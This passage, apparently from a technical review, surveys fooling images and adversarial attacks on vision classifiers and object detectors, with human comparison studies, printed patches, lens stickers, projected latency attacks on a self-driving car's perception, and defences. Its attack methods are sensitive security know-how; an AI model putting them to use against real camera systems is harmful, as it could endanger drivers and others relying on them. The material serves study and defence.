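With 48 patterns and 48 labels, a person who guesses at random matches the network once on average. Anyone with two or more matches therefore counts as above chance, even someone who disagrees with the network on 46 patterns. Zhou and Firestone also counted half of the people with exactly one match as above chance. Dujmović and colleagues calculated that about 45% of people guessing at random would count as above chance by this method, so the 88% in the table should be compared with 45%.

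A small amount of real agreement also raises the measure steeply. If everyone had a 10% chance of matching the network on each pattern, about 98% of people would count as above chance. The first column shows that nearly everyone gets some information from the patterns, and the second shows how little they get. None of the 335 people who chose among 48 labels matched AlexNet on even half of the patterns.

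People probably chose by ruling out labels that didn't fit. This works well when the only alternative is a random label, but much less well with 48 labels if several fit about equally. If people had instead recognised the object in 48% of the patterns and guessed blindly on the rest, they would have scored 74% with two labels, as they did, but 49% with 48 labels, where they scored 10%.

Dujmović and colleagues found that a majority of people chose the network's label for only one of the 48 patterns, which was labelled "chainlink fence" and does look like one. For 21 of the patterns, agreement with the network was at or below chance. When the labels for each pattern were ranked by how many people chose them, the network's label came ninth or tenth on average. A random label would come between 24th and 25th, so the patterns gave people some information, but seldom enough to settle on one object.

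### Alternatives with the same features

If people agree with the network by ruling out labels that don't fit, they should do badly when every label fits. Dujmović and colleagues tested this with ten of the patterns and four labels for each. One pattern contains a fluorescent orange curve, and AlexNet labels it "volcano". The other choices were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", which can all involve a similar shape. People agreed with the network 28.5% of the time, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. A second group, given random alternatives for the same patterns, agreed 49.8% of the time.

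The researchers chose the competing labels by eye to make the task hard, so 28.5% doesn't estimate how well people would do in general. But the network was over 99% confident in its label when choosing among all 1,000 classes, including the competing ones. The features that let the network single out one class only let people narrow the choice to a few.

In the second experiment, Dujmović and colleagues compared patterns within the same class, using the five that Nguyen and colleagues had evolved for each. A separate group of people chose the patterns that looked most and least like the object. With random alternative labels, people agreed with the network well above chance on the patterns that looked most like the object and below chance on those that looked least like it, although the network's confidence was the same for both. If people and the network judged resemblance to a penguin in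 the same way, agreement should have been more similar across the two sets. Because the experiment deliberately used extremes, it shows how widely agreement can vary but gives little information about a typical pattern.

The third experiment covered all four types of picture from the 2014 work, and people chose from ten labels for each picture. They agreed with the network about 26% of the time on the patterns and static made for ImageNet networks, compared with 10% expected from guessing. On pictures that LeNet had labelled as handwritten digits with almost complete certainty, people were only slightly above chance for the regular patterns and exactly at chance for the static.

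In the fourth experiment, Dujmović and colleagues made new static-like images for networks trained on ImageNet. They started with random noise and adjusted it along the gradient until AlexNet or an 18-layer ResNet reached 99% confidence. People saw three of these images and chose the one that matched a label and its example photographs. They did no better than chance for either network or for any single image. This is the clearest case of images that certain networks label confidently but people cannot decipher.

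The difference from the 29% for evolved static may come from how the patterns were found. The evolved static also had to fool the classifier in cropped and mirrored copies, which could favour larger and more visible structure. A gradient search on a single picture doesn't require this. Neither group of researchers tested this explanation.

Zhou and Firestone had conjectured that people would see a resemblance if the noise is visible, if it works on several systems and under different conditions, and if those systems recognise ordinary pictures about as well as people do. For their fifth experiment, which bears on this conjecture, Dujmović and colleagues searched 10,000 evolved patterns for ones that at least nine of ten networks labelled the same way, and used 20 of them. People's agreement with the networks was again well above chance with random alternatives, but slightly below chance with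 competing ones. People agreed with each other more than with the networks.

The conjecture holds if "resemble" means that a pattern looks more like a volcano than like most other things, but not if it means that people would pick out the volcano. The selection of patterns also biased the result towards disagreement, because one of the researchers had already removed any that looked like the object, and people and networks would have agreed most on those.

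### Slight biases from small perturbations

The perturbations in the table were easy to see, and some of the corner patches looked like tiny versions of the object the network reported. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) tested whether people also respond to changes that look like harmless noise. They made two altered copies of a photograph. For a photograph of an omelette, one copy moved a set of networks towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". People saw both copies side by side for as long as they liked and had to choose the more cat-like one.

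With changes of at most 2 of the 255 brightness steps, people chose the copy altered towards the named class 52% of the time. This small difference from 50% was statistically reliable over 389 people. The difference grew with the size of the change, and people chose the altered copy about 56% of the time on average over changes of 2 to 16 steps. In alternate blocks, the question was which copy looked more like a truck, and people's choices shifted accordingly. This rules out the possibility that they simply preferred the sharper or cleaner copy.

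A network that had played no part in making the pictures chose the predicted copy 85.3% of the time in the same kind of test. To put both figures on one scale, suppose that the perturbation decides a share *q* of the choices and the rest are coin tosses. The predicted copy then wins a share of

$$q + \frac{1-q}{2} = \frac{1+q}{2}$$

which gives *q* = 4% for people and about 71% for the network. The influence goes in the same direction but differs greatly in strength.

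Elsayed and Mozer (2024) report in *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too* that people still saw the original object clearly and typically felt that their choice was arbitrary. Veerabadran and colleagues did get people to misidentify objects more often by showing heavily altered pictures very briefly, for example when they had to choose between "dog" and "cat". The error rate was 4 to 9 percentage points higher than with the same perturbations turned upside down, but some of this increase may have occurred because the noise covered important parts of the animal.

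When people compared perturbations made with a vision transformer to those made with a convolutional network, they more often chose the transformer's as resembling the named class. The transformer's perturbations tended to follow edges in the photograph. Both networks had about the same accuracy, so a network's accuracy does not determine how much its perturbations affect people.

### Noise that a network treats as a photograph

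Two colours can look identical even though they consist of different mixtures of light. Vision scientists call such pairs metamers, because the eye turns both into the same signals. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, made the equivalent for networks. They gave a network a photograph *x*₀, recorded the numbers *f*ₛ(*x*₀) that it computed at some stage *s*, and then used gradients to change a picture of random noise until it produced nearly the same numbers:

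$$\min_x \; \lVert f_s(x) - f_s(x_0) \rVert$$

Each later stage uses only the output of earlier ones, so if the numbers for both pictures match at one stage, they match at every later stage, and the network gives both pictures the same label. If the network discards only details that people also ignore when they recognise objects, people should recognise the metamer too.

Feather and colleagues tested whether people could recognise metamers made from ten image networks. Two groups of about 20 people sorted the pictures into 16 categories. They recognised the metamers from the networks' early stages, where the picture still has to be close to the photograph. Their accuracy fell with later stages, and at the last ones it was close to the 1 in 16 expected from guessing. Many of these pictures look like noise, and the researchers found no reliable pattern in people's wrong answers. Neither larger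 training collections nor training without labels removed the problem. Some changes to training or design made the metamers easier to recognise, but still much harder than photographs.

A metamer from a late stage of the network is in effect a fooling image, but it is made differently. Gradient ascent maximises the network's confidence in one class, which can produce unusual activations inside the network. A metamer has to reproduce the activations of a real photograph, so the network's response is ordinary even though the picture is unrecognisable. Searching for extreme scores is therefore not the only way to produce unrecognisable pictures.

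Feather and colleagues also tested each network's metamers on other networks. The metamers that other networks recognised were also easier for people to recognise, which suggests that much of the gap comes from quirks of individual networks rather than from something all networks share and people lack. *MAME*, a 2026 paper on finding metamers using people's responses, still cites significant differences between the behaviour of people and advanced networks.

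### Letters and faces in pure noise

People sometimes report objects in noise. In *Superstitious Perceptions Reveal Properties of Internal Representations* (2003), Gosselin and Schyns asked people to look for the letter S in white noise. The noise contained no S, but the observers firmly believed that they had seen one.

Rieth, Lee and colleagues (2011), in *Faces in the mist*, ran a larger version with 699 students. The first pictures contained faces or letters that were easy to see, and the next ones contained fainter examples. Then, without telling the students, the researchers showed only noise made of dark blobs, each picture for at most 0.6 seconds. Students reported a face or letter in 32% to 36% of the 480 noise pictures, and most said afterwards that they were convinced some of the pictures had contained one. Liu, Li and colleagues (2014), in *Seeing Jesus in toast*, found similar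 rates of 34% for faces and 38% for letters. They also scanned people's brains. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *A Closer Look at the Face in Your Toast*, an area that responds to real faces was also more active when people reported faces that were not there.

These rates depend on a strong suggestion. Rieth and colleagues told the students to report a face about half the time and added that people who feel they are guessing can be quite accurate, so some of the "yes" answers were probably attempts to follow the instructions. In *Anomalous visual experience is linked to perceptual uncertainty and visual imagery vividness* (2020), Salge, Pollmann and Reeder repeated the experiment and told a second group to answer "yes" only if they thought they had actually seen a face. They found only weak evidence that this reduced the number of reports, but with about 40 people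 per group, they could easily have missed a moderate effect. In a pilot with three seconds of moving noise, people answered "no face" 88.5% of the time.

Expectations affect what people report seeing even when half of the displays do contain a figure. Szymanek, Senderecka and Hohol (2026) showed 74 people moving displays of either a walking person or a scrambled version of the movement, hidden in visual noise. They told one group that 75% of the displays contained a walker and the other group that 25% did. The first group reported a walker more often, and the difference was largest when the noise was heaviest.

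The noise itself can also affect people's answers. Rieth and colleagues compared the brightness of each pixel with people's answers across all the noise pictures. When the researchers had drawn an oval on every picture, the pixels linked to a "yes" formed a rough pattern of eyes, nose and mouth, so the students were responding partly to chance arrangements of blobs that slightly resembled a face. Salge and colleagues found no such pattern, but they used no oval and had far fewer people.

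In all these experiments, the researchers told people in advance to look for one kind of thing. A person told that half the pictures contain faces has little reason to keep answering "no". Similarly, training a classifier only on pictures of its own classes does little to make it output low confidence in all of them.

### Forced guesses and confident reports

Zhou and Firestone doubt that the people in their experiments truly recognised most of the patterns. They distinguish between looking like something and looking to be that thing. A cloud can look like a dog without anyone thinking it is one. An ordinary classifier cannot express this difference, and the people in the experiments couldn't either, because they had to choose a label. On this view, people and networks were both just picking the best label available.

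This explains why a network gives a pattern some label, but not why it reports 99% confidence. Zhou and Firestone suggest that softmax could turn human votes into high confidence too. Whether it does depends on whether the scores are numbers of votes or shares of the group. Suppose that 167 people look at the eight pictures of static, that 48 choose the same one, and that 17 choose each of the others. Softmax gives the favourite almost 100% if it is applied to the numbers of votes, but only about 15% if it is applied to the shares. The high figure would not mean that anyone was sure, and a network's high figure doesn't show certainty either. Even so, a network's output still favours one label when there are 999 others, whereas people's preference mostly disappears when three of the alternatives are well chosen.

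Human and machine errors match most closely on pictures that nobody had optimised. *Faces in Places* ('t Hart, Abresch and Einhäuser, 2011) collected places in ordinary video where a common face-detection program had wrongly found a face. People saw pairs of small sections of the pictures for a fiftieth of a second and were asked to look towards the face. They mistook the program's false faces for real ones more often than they mistook other sections without a face. The program was much simpler than a modern network, but its errors came from things in the scene that look a little like faces.

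A search can go far beyond such resemblances, because it can exploit anything that raises a score. It can also read a network's gradients or get 50,000 answers from it about a single picture, which nobody can do with a person. All the experiments with patterns and perturbations therefore tested whether pictures made for networks transfer to people, and dots made for one network rarely transfer even to another. The results show that people are mostly not fooled by the pictures that fool networks, but they leave open whether some other picture of scattered dots would make a person confidently report a fountain. People can often guess which of two labels a network gave a regular pattern, but they cannot do this with static made using gradients. Their own confident false reports have so far come from noise in which they expected to find a particular thing.

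## False objects in cameras and object detectors

All the patterns described so far went into a network as exact pixel values. In most working systems a camera supplies those values, so an attacker without access to the stored picture has to print the pattern, project it onto something or stick it on the lens. Printing and photographing the pattern change its colours, blur its details and shift its position.

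### What a camera does to a pattern

Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, calculated how much detail a printed square on a vehicle roof loses when a camera films it from the air. Their pattern was 256 cells wide on a square 2 metres across, and each pixel of the picture covered 5.6 centimetres. The number of cells across one pixel is therefore

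256 × 0.056 / 2.0 ≈ 7.2

and each pixel averages about 51 cells. A single white cell on a black background would give its pixel only about 2% of full brightness. The scattered one-pixel dots of SPOOF would almost disappear. Printers also cannot reproduce every colour that a search may choose.

A slight camera movement can be just as damaging, because the network then multiplies each pixel value by a different weight, so many of the small contributions that the search had chosen to add up can cancel out. This would explain why the dots made for OpenCLIP rarely worked after slight cropping.

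Patches designed digitally can fail once printed, even on an expensive printer. *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025) describes tests of patches made with standard digital methods to disrupt the recognition of nearby objects, and printed on a machine costing about $35,000. In one set of tests, the software still recognised the real objects with an average confidence of 88%.

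### Optimising for many views at once

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, introduced the usual remedy, which they call expectation over transformation. The computer simulates what might happen to a pattern on its way to the network, such as rotation, resizing, camera noise and changes in lighting. It then searches for a pattern *x* that works well on average:

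$$\max_x \; \mathbb{E}_t\left[\log p(t(x))\right]$$

where *t* is a random combination of such changes, *t*(*x*) is the changed picture and *p* is the confidence in the desired class. In each step, the computer draws new random changes, calculates the gradient for each changed picture and moves the pattern in the average direction.

The logarithm heavily penalises patterns that fail from some angles. Suppose one pattern gets 99.9% confidence from the front but 0.01% from each side. Its average logarithm is −6.1. A pattern that gets 60% from all three directions averages −0.5, so the search favours it.

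Athalye and colleagues used the method to alter the surfaces of two 3D-printed objects and photographed each one 100 times from various angles. Inception v3, the network they wanted to fool, labelled a turtle "rifle" in 82% of the photographs and a baseball "espresso" in 59%. These are adversarial perturbations of real objects, but the same averaging works for patterns made from scratch. However, a pattern that has to work under more varied conditions generally needs larger changes, which are easier for people to notice.

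### The toaster patch

*Adversarial Patch* (Brown, Mané and colleagues, 2017) used this averaging to make a sticker that works in almost any scene. Given a photograph of a banana and a notebook on a table, VGG16 reported "banana" with 97% confidence. When the researchers put the printed sticker on the table, the label changed to "toaster" with 99% confidence, although the banana was still in full view.

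During the search, the computer pasted the patch onto random ImageNet photographs at random positions, sizes and angles. It optimised the patch for five networks together, including VGG16, so the banana demonstration was a white-box test. The researchers also made a patch with four of the networks and tried it on the fifth. For each patch size, they digitally inserted the patch into 400 photographs. According to BBC News' *Psychedelic toasters fool image recognition tech*, the patch worked consistently when it filled at least 10% of the scene. A photograph of a real toaster was much less effective, even at larger sizes.

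Brown and colleagues suggest that this happens because every training photograph has only one correct label, even if it shows several objects. A network therefore learns to pick out the most prominent object, and the patch provides stronger evidence for its class than any real object does. The BBC's headline suggests that the patch may also mean something to people.

The results were weaker outside the experimenters' own networks. The printed patch had some effect on Demitasse, a phone app for recognising objects, but only if it filled a large part of the picture.

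### Dots on the lens

A pattern on the camera itself affects everything the camera films. Li, Schmidt and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial camera stickers*, printed small dots on transparent film and stuck the film over a lens. A dot so close to the lens is far out of focus, so it appears in the picture as a large, blurry, translucent spot. At each pixel, the result is approximately

new value = (1 − *α*) × old value + *α* × colour of the dot

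where *α* is the opacity, which is highest in the middle of the spot and fades towards its edge. If *α* is 0.3, a black dot darkens a white pixel from 1 to 0.7. Printing a smaller dot does not make the spot smaller beyond a certain point, only fainter. This rules out the fine detail that most digital patterns rely on.

Li and colleagues photographed a scene with and without a printed dot to measure the size and opacity of the spot it made in the photo, and repeated this for 50 dots. They then searched only spots they knew they could produce, in ten colours. For each dot, the computer tried every colour at 2,025 positions and kept the best combination. It went through the dots repeatedly, then used gradients to adjust their positions.

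Researchers tested stickers with six dots, each meant to produce a particular wrong label, on five videos of 1,000 frames each, using ResNet-50 as the classifier. It labeled a keyboard "mouse" in 55% of frames, a street sign "guitar pick" in 61%, and a coffee mug "candle" in 43%. Over all five videos, it gave the intended wrong label in about half of the frames and the correct label in 27%. These were physical tests from changing angles and distances, but each video showed only one object, and the researchers had white-box access to the network. On the ImageNet test photographs, simulated dots made the classifier label keyboards as mice only 36% of the time.

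The dots are a physical form of adversarial perturbation because they change the label of a real object. *GhostImage* (2020) describes a way to create false objects without touching the camera, by shining patterned light at it and using the reflections inside the lens.

### How an object detector can report a false object

An object detector draws a box around each object it finds and labels each box. Unlike a plain classifier, it can report nothing. *Phantom Sponges* (Shapira, Zolfi and colleagues, 2022) describes the steps in YOLO, a widely used family of detectors. The network first proposes a fixed number of candidate boxes all over the picture. Each box has an objectness score, the confidence that it contains any object, and a score for each class. The program multiplies the objectness score by the highest class score and discards the box if the result is below a threshold, typically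 0.25. For example, a box with an objectness score of 0.5 and a highest class score of 0.6 gets 0.30, so the program keeps it.

Several of the remaining boxes often surround the same object, so the program removes duplicates by non-maximum suppression. It keeps the box with the highest score, discards the boxes that overlap it too much, and repeats this with the rest. It measures overlap by dividing the area that two boxes share by the total area they cover. For example, two boxes of 100 by 100 pixels, one shifted sideways by 20 pixels, share 8,000 pixels out of 12,000. Their overlap is 0.67, above the usual limit of 0.45, so the program discards the one with the lower score.

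A false object enters at the scoring step, when a pattern raises an empty candidate box's score above the threshold. Removing duplicates does not eliminate an isolated false box, because this step only compares boxes with each other and never checks whether they contain anything.

### Printed patches in ordinary places

In *APRICOT*, Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2019) tested whether printed patterns can produce such boxes. They made 60 patches, each meant to make one of three detectors report one of ten objects, such as an apple, a suitcase or a person. Twenty volunteers took 1,011 photos of the patches in public places with their phones. The table shows how often a detector reported the intended object, with a score above 0.30, at a patch made for that detector.

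| Detector | Digital patches | Printed patches | Digital, under 10% of the picture | Printed, under 10% of the picture |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Faster R-CNN | 50% | 17% | 7% | 15% |
| SSD | 23% | 6% | 3% | 1% |
| RetinaNet | 39% | 3% | 5% | 1% |

Much of the drop in success from digital to printed patches in the first two columns probably comes from size. The digital patches filled 5% to 25% of the picture, while the printed ones typically filled about 2%. Smaller digital patches also did badly, and on Faster R-CNN they did worse than printed patches of similar size. Large printed patches often worked, but there were too few photographs of them to give reliable rates.

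The detectors reported some object at their own printed patches much more often, in 20% to 43% of the photographs. Many of the reported objects were kites, umbrellas or doughnuts, depending on the patch's shape. Mistaking a bright square of card for a kite is less surprising than mistaking it for a person. Some patches also contained areas that looked like the intended object, such as an apple.

More recent printed tests have mostly tried to hide real objects or change their labels. They show whether patterns still work when printed, but provide less evidence about false objects. In *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026), a printed patch made YOLOv5 report a bottle as a chair or a television, but with two other bottles the detector still reported a bottle, although in the wrong place. In *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object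 Detection* (2025), a person held a patch on A4 paper in front of an approaching car. The detector missed the person completely, but detected them with over 90% confidence when the paper was blank.

Tests filmed from the air gave less consistent results. In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026), printed patches lowered a detector's scores for cars, but the design that worked best digitally was not the best in print. Shrestha and colleagues detected no effect from their printed squares, but their test was too small to show whether the squares had failed. It could not rule out a success rate of up to 13.3%, and their simulations had predicted 12.1%.

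### Thousands of boxes at once

Shapira and colleagues used false objects to slow a detector down. They searched for one faint pattern to add to every frame of a driving video. The pattern was meant to raise the scores of as many candidate boxes as possible to the threshold and to make the boxes small, so that the program would not discard them as overlapping duplicates. The search could also favour patterns that left the real detections intact. The table shows averages for YOLOv5 on driving photographs.

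| Pattern | Boxes above the threshold | Time to remove duplicates | Real objects still detected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 80 | 2.2 ms | 100% |
| Balanced | 9,000 | 13 ms | 77% |
| As many boxes as possible | 19,200 | 37.1 ms | 18% |

If no boxes overlap, the program has to compare every box with every other. For *n* boxes, that is *n*(*n* − 1)/2 comparisons, or 3,160 for 80 boxes and about 184 million for 19,200. Shapira and colleagues call this growth factorial, but it is quadratic. The measured time rises much less steeply than the number of comparisons, though on video the strongest pattern still cut the speed from about 40 frames per second to 16.

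Random noise of the same strength did not slow the detector, so the slowdown depends on how the pattern is chosen. The pattern made for YOLOv5 hid most of the real objects from YOLOv3 and YOLOv4 instead of producing large numbers of false boxes. A pattern optimised for all three versions worked on all three. In all these tests, the researchers changed the frames digitally, which an attacker could do only with access to the data between the camera and the detector.

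Some newer detectors, including YOLOv10 and YOLO26, don't need a separate step to remove duplicate detections. *TrackFlood* (2026) reports that flooding these detectors with false objects instead delays the next program, which tracks objects from frame to frame.

### False objects outdoors

In 2025, Muller, Song and colleagues presented outdoor tests of a similar attack in *Investigating Physical Latency Attacks against Camera-based Perception*. They projected patterns onto walls, signs and garage doors while an experimental self-driving car drove, turned and parked nearby. They did this 34 times, 15 in daylight. A computer adapted the patterns to the scene about 29 times per second. The researchers then replayed the car's recordings through YOLOv5 and a tracking program on several chips.

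The average processing time on the type of chip installed in the car was 1.79 seconds, compared with 0.06 seconds for ordinary driving video. A car travelling at 50 kilometres per hour covers about 25 metres in 1.79 seconds. A low-power chip took up to 8.1 seconds, while the fastest chip averaged 0.17 seconds. An earlier attempt with printed patches had reached only 0.03 seconds, which is within the normal range.

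The false objects appeared outdoors, but under conditions that favoured the attack. Muller and colleagues knew the detector's weights, and the delay did not transfer even to other sizes of YOLOv5. Surfaces they could project onto had to fill at least half of the camera's view, and the brightest parts of the pattern were on average 81% brighter than their surroundings. A human driver stayed in control throughout, and crashes occurred only in a simulator.

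Commercial systems are harder to fool because their networks are secret. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), however, reports that altered signs consistently misled the sign recognition of one commercial car in real driving. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four recent car models with stickers meant to hide stop signs and speed limit signs. Of the 30 combinations of car, sign and sticker they tried, 28 failed in all three runs. The other two hid the stop sign in every run, both times from the same car. The success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% for transfer between research networks in the papers that introduced these methods.

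This low rate may not apply to false signs. Wang and colleagues found that three of the four cars kept a sign in memory until they had driven past its position, even when the researchers showed it for one second, then hid it for a minute. A sticker that hides a sign from such a car has to work every time the system could detect the sign, whereas a false sign has to work only once. If the system has ten independent chances to detect a sign, and each attack has a 50% chance of working each time, hiding the sign succeeds with a probability of 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%, and creating a false one with a probability of 1 − 0.5¹⁰, or about 99.9%. Real chances are not independent, because a pattern that fails in one frame will often fail in the next. Wang and colleagues measured the cars' memory with genuine signs and did not test false ones.

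## Training and screening classifiers against fooling images

A defence against fooling images can change how a classifier trains or add a check that rejects suspicious pictures. The easier test for either kind counts how many fooling images made for the undefended classifier still work. The harder test runs a new search for fooling images with the defence in place, and a defence can fail it completely even after a perfect result on the easier one.

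### An extra class for fooling images

The simplest defence is to give the classifier a separate class for fooling images. Nguyen and colleagues evolved regular patterns that fooled a network, added them to the training pictures as a new class and trained a new network. They then evolved new patterns against that network.

Training networks on fooling images did not work on MNIST. The first round added 6,000 patterns to the training set, about as many as there are training pictures of each digit, and each later round added 1,000 more. Each new network learned to recognise the old patterns, but evolution found new ones that the network labelled as digits with 99.99% confidence. After 15 rounds, a quarter of the training pictures were fooling images, and the networks were as easy to fool as before.

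On ImageNet, Nguyen and colleagues put 9,000 patterns in the new class, about seven times as many pictures as an ordinary class has, because a smaller number had not prevented fooling. When they evolved new patterns against the retrained network, the median confidence fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. The network also assigned to the fooling class 45 of 70 recognisable pictures that visitors to PicBreeder had bred, so it had learned to recognise the style of pictures drawn by CPPNs. The researchers suspect that this style is easier to tell apart from photographs than from handwritten digits. Recognising it gives the network no obvious advantage against static or scattered dots.

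Gupta and colleagues tried the same defence on three ImageNet classifiers, with 10,000 fooling images in the extra class. The table shows the median confidence that new searches reached before and after retraining.

| Classifier | Regular patterns | Static | SPOOF |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlexNet | 90.81% → 83.97% | 99.91% → 99.72% | 96.85% → 97.24% |
| ResNet-50 | 51.62% → 60.05% | 79.51% → 2.60% | 98.02% → 99.72% |
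| ViT-B/16 | 79.48% → 75.42% | 99.49% → 99.95% | 99.61% → 99.99% |

The defence clearly worked only against static on ResNet-50. Even there the mean confidence was 16.06%, so a minority of classes remained easy to fool, and SPOOF's dots fooled the same network almost completely. But SPOOF had 150,000 trials per class after retraining and only 50,000 before, so its results before and after can't be compared fairly. Gupta and colleagues allowed the longer search because the confidence was still rising after 50,000 trials. The longer search would not deter many attackers, since it took half an hour for all 1,000 classes on AlexNet and under five hours on the vision transformer.

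For regular patterns on AlexNet, training on fooling images lowered the median confidence by 76 percentage points in the 2014 study but by only 7 in the 2025 study, although both used a similar number of fooling images. This is probably because Nguyen and colleagues trained a whole new network, while Gupta and colleagues retrained only the last layer. If the earlier layers produce similar outputs for a pattern and a photograph of a lion, new weights in the last layer can do little to separate the two. The 2025 results therefore probably underestimate what full retraining could achieve, at least against patterns like those in the training set.

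An extra class also has a weakness that comes from softmax. Because the confidences sum to one, any change that raises the confidence for "lion" lowers the combined confidence for all the other classes, including the fooling class. An attacker can therefore work against the defence with the old search unchanged.

### Training for low confidence on noise

Hein and colleagues kept the original classes and trained networks to spread their confidence evenly when the picture is noise. Their training program minimises

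$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} -\log p_{y_i}(x_i) \;+\; \lambda \, \mathbb{E}_z\left[\max_{|u - z| \le \epsilon} \; \max_k \; \log p_k(u)\right]$$

The first part is the ordinary penalty, averaged over *N* training pictures *x*ᵢ with correct labels *y*ᵢ. In the second part, *z* is a random noise picture, and *u* is any picture whose values all lie within *ε* of those in *z*. This part uses the highest confidence the network gives to any class *k* for any such *u*. The number *λ* sets how much the second part counts. In words, the network should label photographs correctly and have low confidence in every class, even for the most misleading picture near each noise picture.

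With ten classes, the second part is 0 if the network is certain and falls to −2.30, the logarithm of 10%, if it spreads its confidence evenly. Hein and colleagues set *λ* to 1, so half of the pictures in each training step were noise. They set *ε* to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1 and approximated the worst picture with 40 gradient steps. They also trained networks on plain noise, without searching for the worst picture nearby. The table shows the average top confidence of the CIFAR-10 networks.

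| Test pictures | Ordinary training | Plain noise added | Worst-case noise added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real test photographs | 94.9% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| Noise | 82.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Worst-case noise | 100.0% | 98.5% | 11.2% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 80.0% | 32.7% | 26.3% |
| Photographs from CIFAR-100 | 76.4% | 76.1% | 76.4% |
| Photographs with adversarial perturbations | 100.0% | 100.0% | 63.3% |

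Training on worst-case noise reduced the network's confidence on such noise from 100% to 11.2%, close to the minimum of 10% for ten classes. The test used 200 gradient steps to find the worst-case noise, five times as many as in training. The network's error rate on real photographs was 8.44%, slightly lower than the 8.87% after ordinary training.

Training on plain noise lowered the confidence on new noise to 10%, but a search nearby still raised it to 98.5%. As with random and selected dots, random changes mostly cancel out, while the changes that a search selects add up. Random examples therefore almost never include the pictures that a search finds, and a network can learn to have low confidence on every noise picture in its training while its confidence still rises steeply close by. On MNIST, however, training on plain noise was enough to lower even the worst-case confidence to 10.2%.

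The defence works best on noise like that used in training. Confidence on photographs from CIFAR-100, which show other kinds of object, did not change. Hein and colleagues also repeated their experiment with noise that they brightened and clipped to valid pixel values. The share of these pictures classified with more than 95% confidence fell from 99.9% to 3.4% on the CIFAR-10 network, but only from 99.9% to 50.2% on the house-number network. They did not test evolved patterns or dots on black. A mostly black picture differs from their noise by far more than 0.3 at many pixels, so the training does not directly limit the network's confidence on it.

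*RODEO* (2025) also found that the choice of negative examples matters. It compares how well detectors separate normal pictures from outliers after training on different kinds of outlier. A detector's score is the chance that it ranks a random outlier as stranger than a random normal picture, so guessing would score 50%.

| Outliers used in training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, under attack | Head CT scans | Head CT scans, under attack |
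| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random noise | 64.4% | 15.2% | 59.0% | 0.5% |
| ImageNet photographs | 87.3% | 69.3% | 61.8% | 1.3% |
| Outliers adapted to each collection | 87.4% | 70.2% | 87.3% | 68.6% |

When the detectors had trained with only random noise as outliers, the attack made them rank nearly every pair of CT scans in the wrong order. ImageNet photographs worked well as outliers for a detector that handles other small photographs but were nearly useless for CT scans. Negative examples seem to help most when they resemble the pictures the detector has to judge.

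### Adversarial training

Adversarial training, which trains a network on the worst small change to each real picture, is the most widely tested defence against adversarial perturbations. The public ranking RobustBench tests such networks with a standard set of four attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 networks from the ranking with ordinary classifiers. The table shows the most robust network for each collection.

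| Collection | Largest change per value | Accuracy on unaltered photographs | Accuracy under attack | Best ordinary classifier, unaltered photographs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 91.00% |

On ImageNet, a change of at most 4 of the 255 brightness steps makes the most robust network mislabel more than a third of the photographs. Its accuracy on unaltered photographs is also about 12 percentage points lower than that of the best ordinary classifier. Part of that gap comes from differences in design. The robust networks were less accurate than ordinary networks of the same or a similar design by an average of 7.6 points on CIFAR-10, 8.5 on ImageNet and 17.5 on CIFAR-100. For about half of the networks, Bunzel had no accuracy figure for the exact design and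 used the figure for a related one. The newest network in the comparison dates from 2024, so the table may miss later progress.

These scores do not measure resistance to fooling images. Adversarial training controls a network's answers only for images very close to real photographs, and a black square with dots is far from any of them. Borji tested whether resistance to small perturbations carries over to large changes by altering CIFAR-10 photographs until they looked like coloured noise, while the network kept its original label. In a pilot with five people, recognition fell to about 8% for the most heavily altered pictures. The method worked on every picture, both for an ordinary ResNet-18 and for an adversarially trained one that had 45% accuracy under ordinary attacks. Across the defences Borji tried, resistance to small perturbations was practically uncorrelated with resistance to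 these large changes.

This result can be reconciled with the recognisable animals that Santurkar and colleagues obtained from an adversarially trained network, because the two searches have different aims. Santurkar and colleagues added evidence for a class to a blurry picture, while Borji started with a photograph that already had enough evidence and changed everything else as much as possible. Adversarial training can alter the kind of picture that the first method tends to find without making the network sensitive to the damage that Borji's method does to a photograph.

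Two robust networks can also classify the same picture differently, in which case at least one of them must differ from people. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* cites earlier work on small pictures in which searching for such disagreements often produced unrecognisable images. The paper's own experiment avoided this by searching only among the outputs of an image generator. It produced 1,008 pictures that two robust ImageNet classifiers labelled differently, for example as "lion" and "race car", and 60 people chose between the two labels.

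The four classifiers used in the search matched people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time. The design largely guarantees an average of about 50%, because exactly one of the two classifiers can match each choice. The results for 17 other robust classifiers are more informative because those classifiers weren't used to make the pictures. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Robust networks thus often agree with people, but still differ from them on pictures that people label fairly consistently.

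### Screening out unfamiliar pictures

Screening leaves the classifier as it is and adds a test for out-of-distribution inputs. A program calculates a score for each picture and rejects it if the score is on the wrong side of a threshold. Engineers usually set the threshold so that 95% of ordinary pictures pass.

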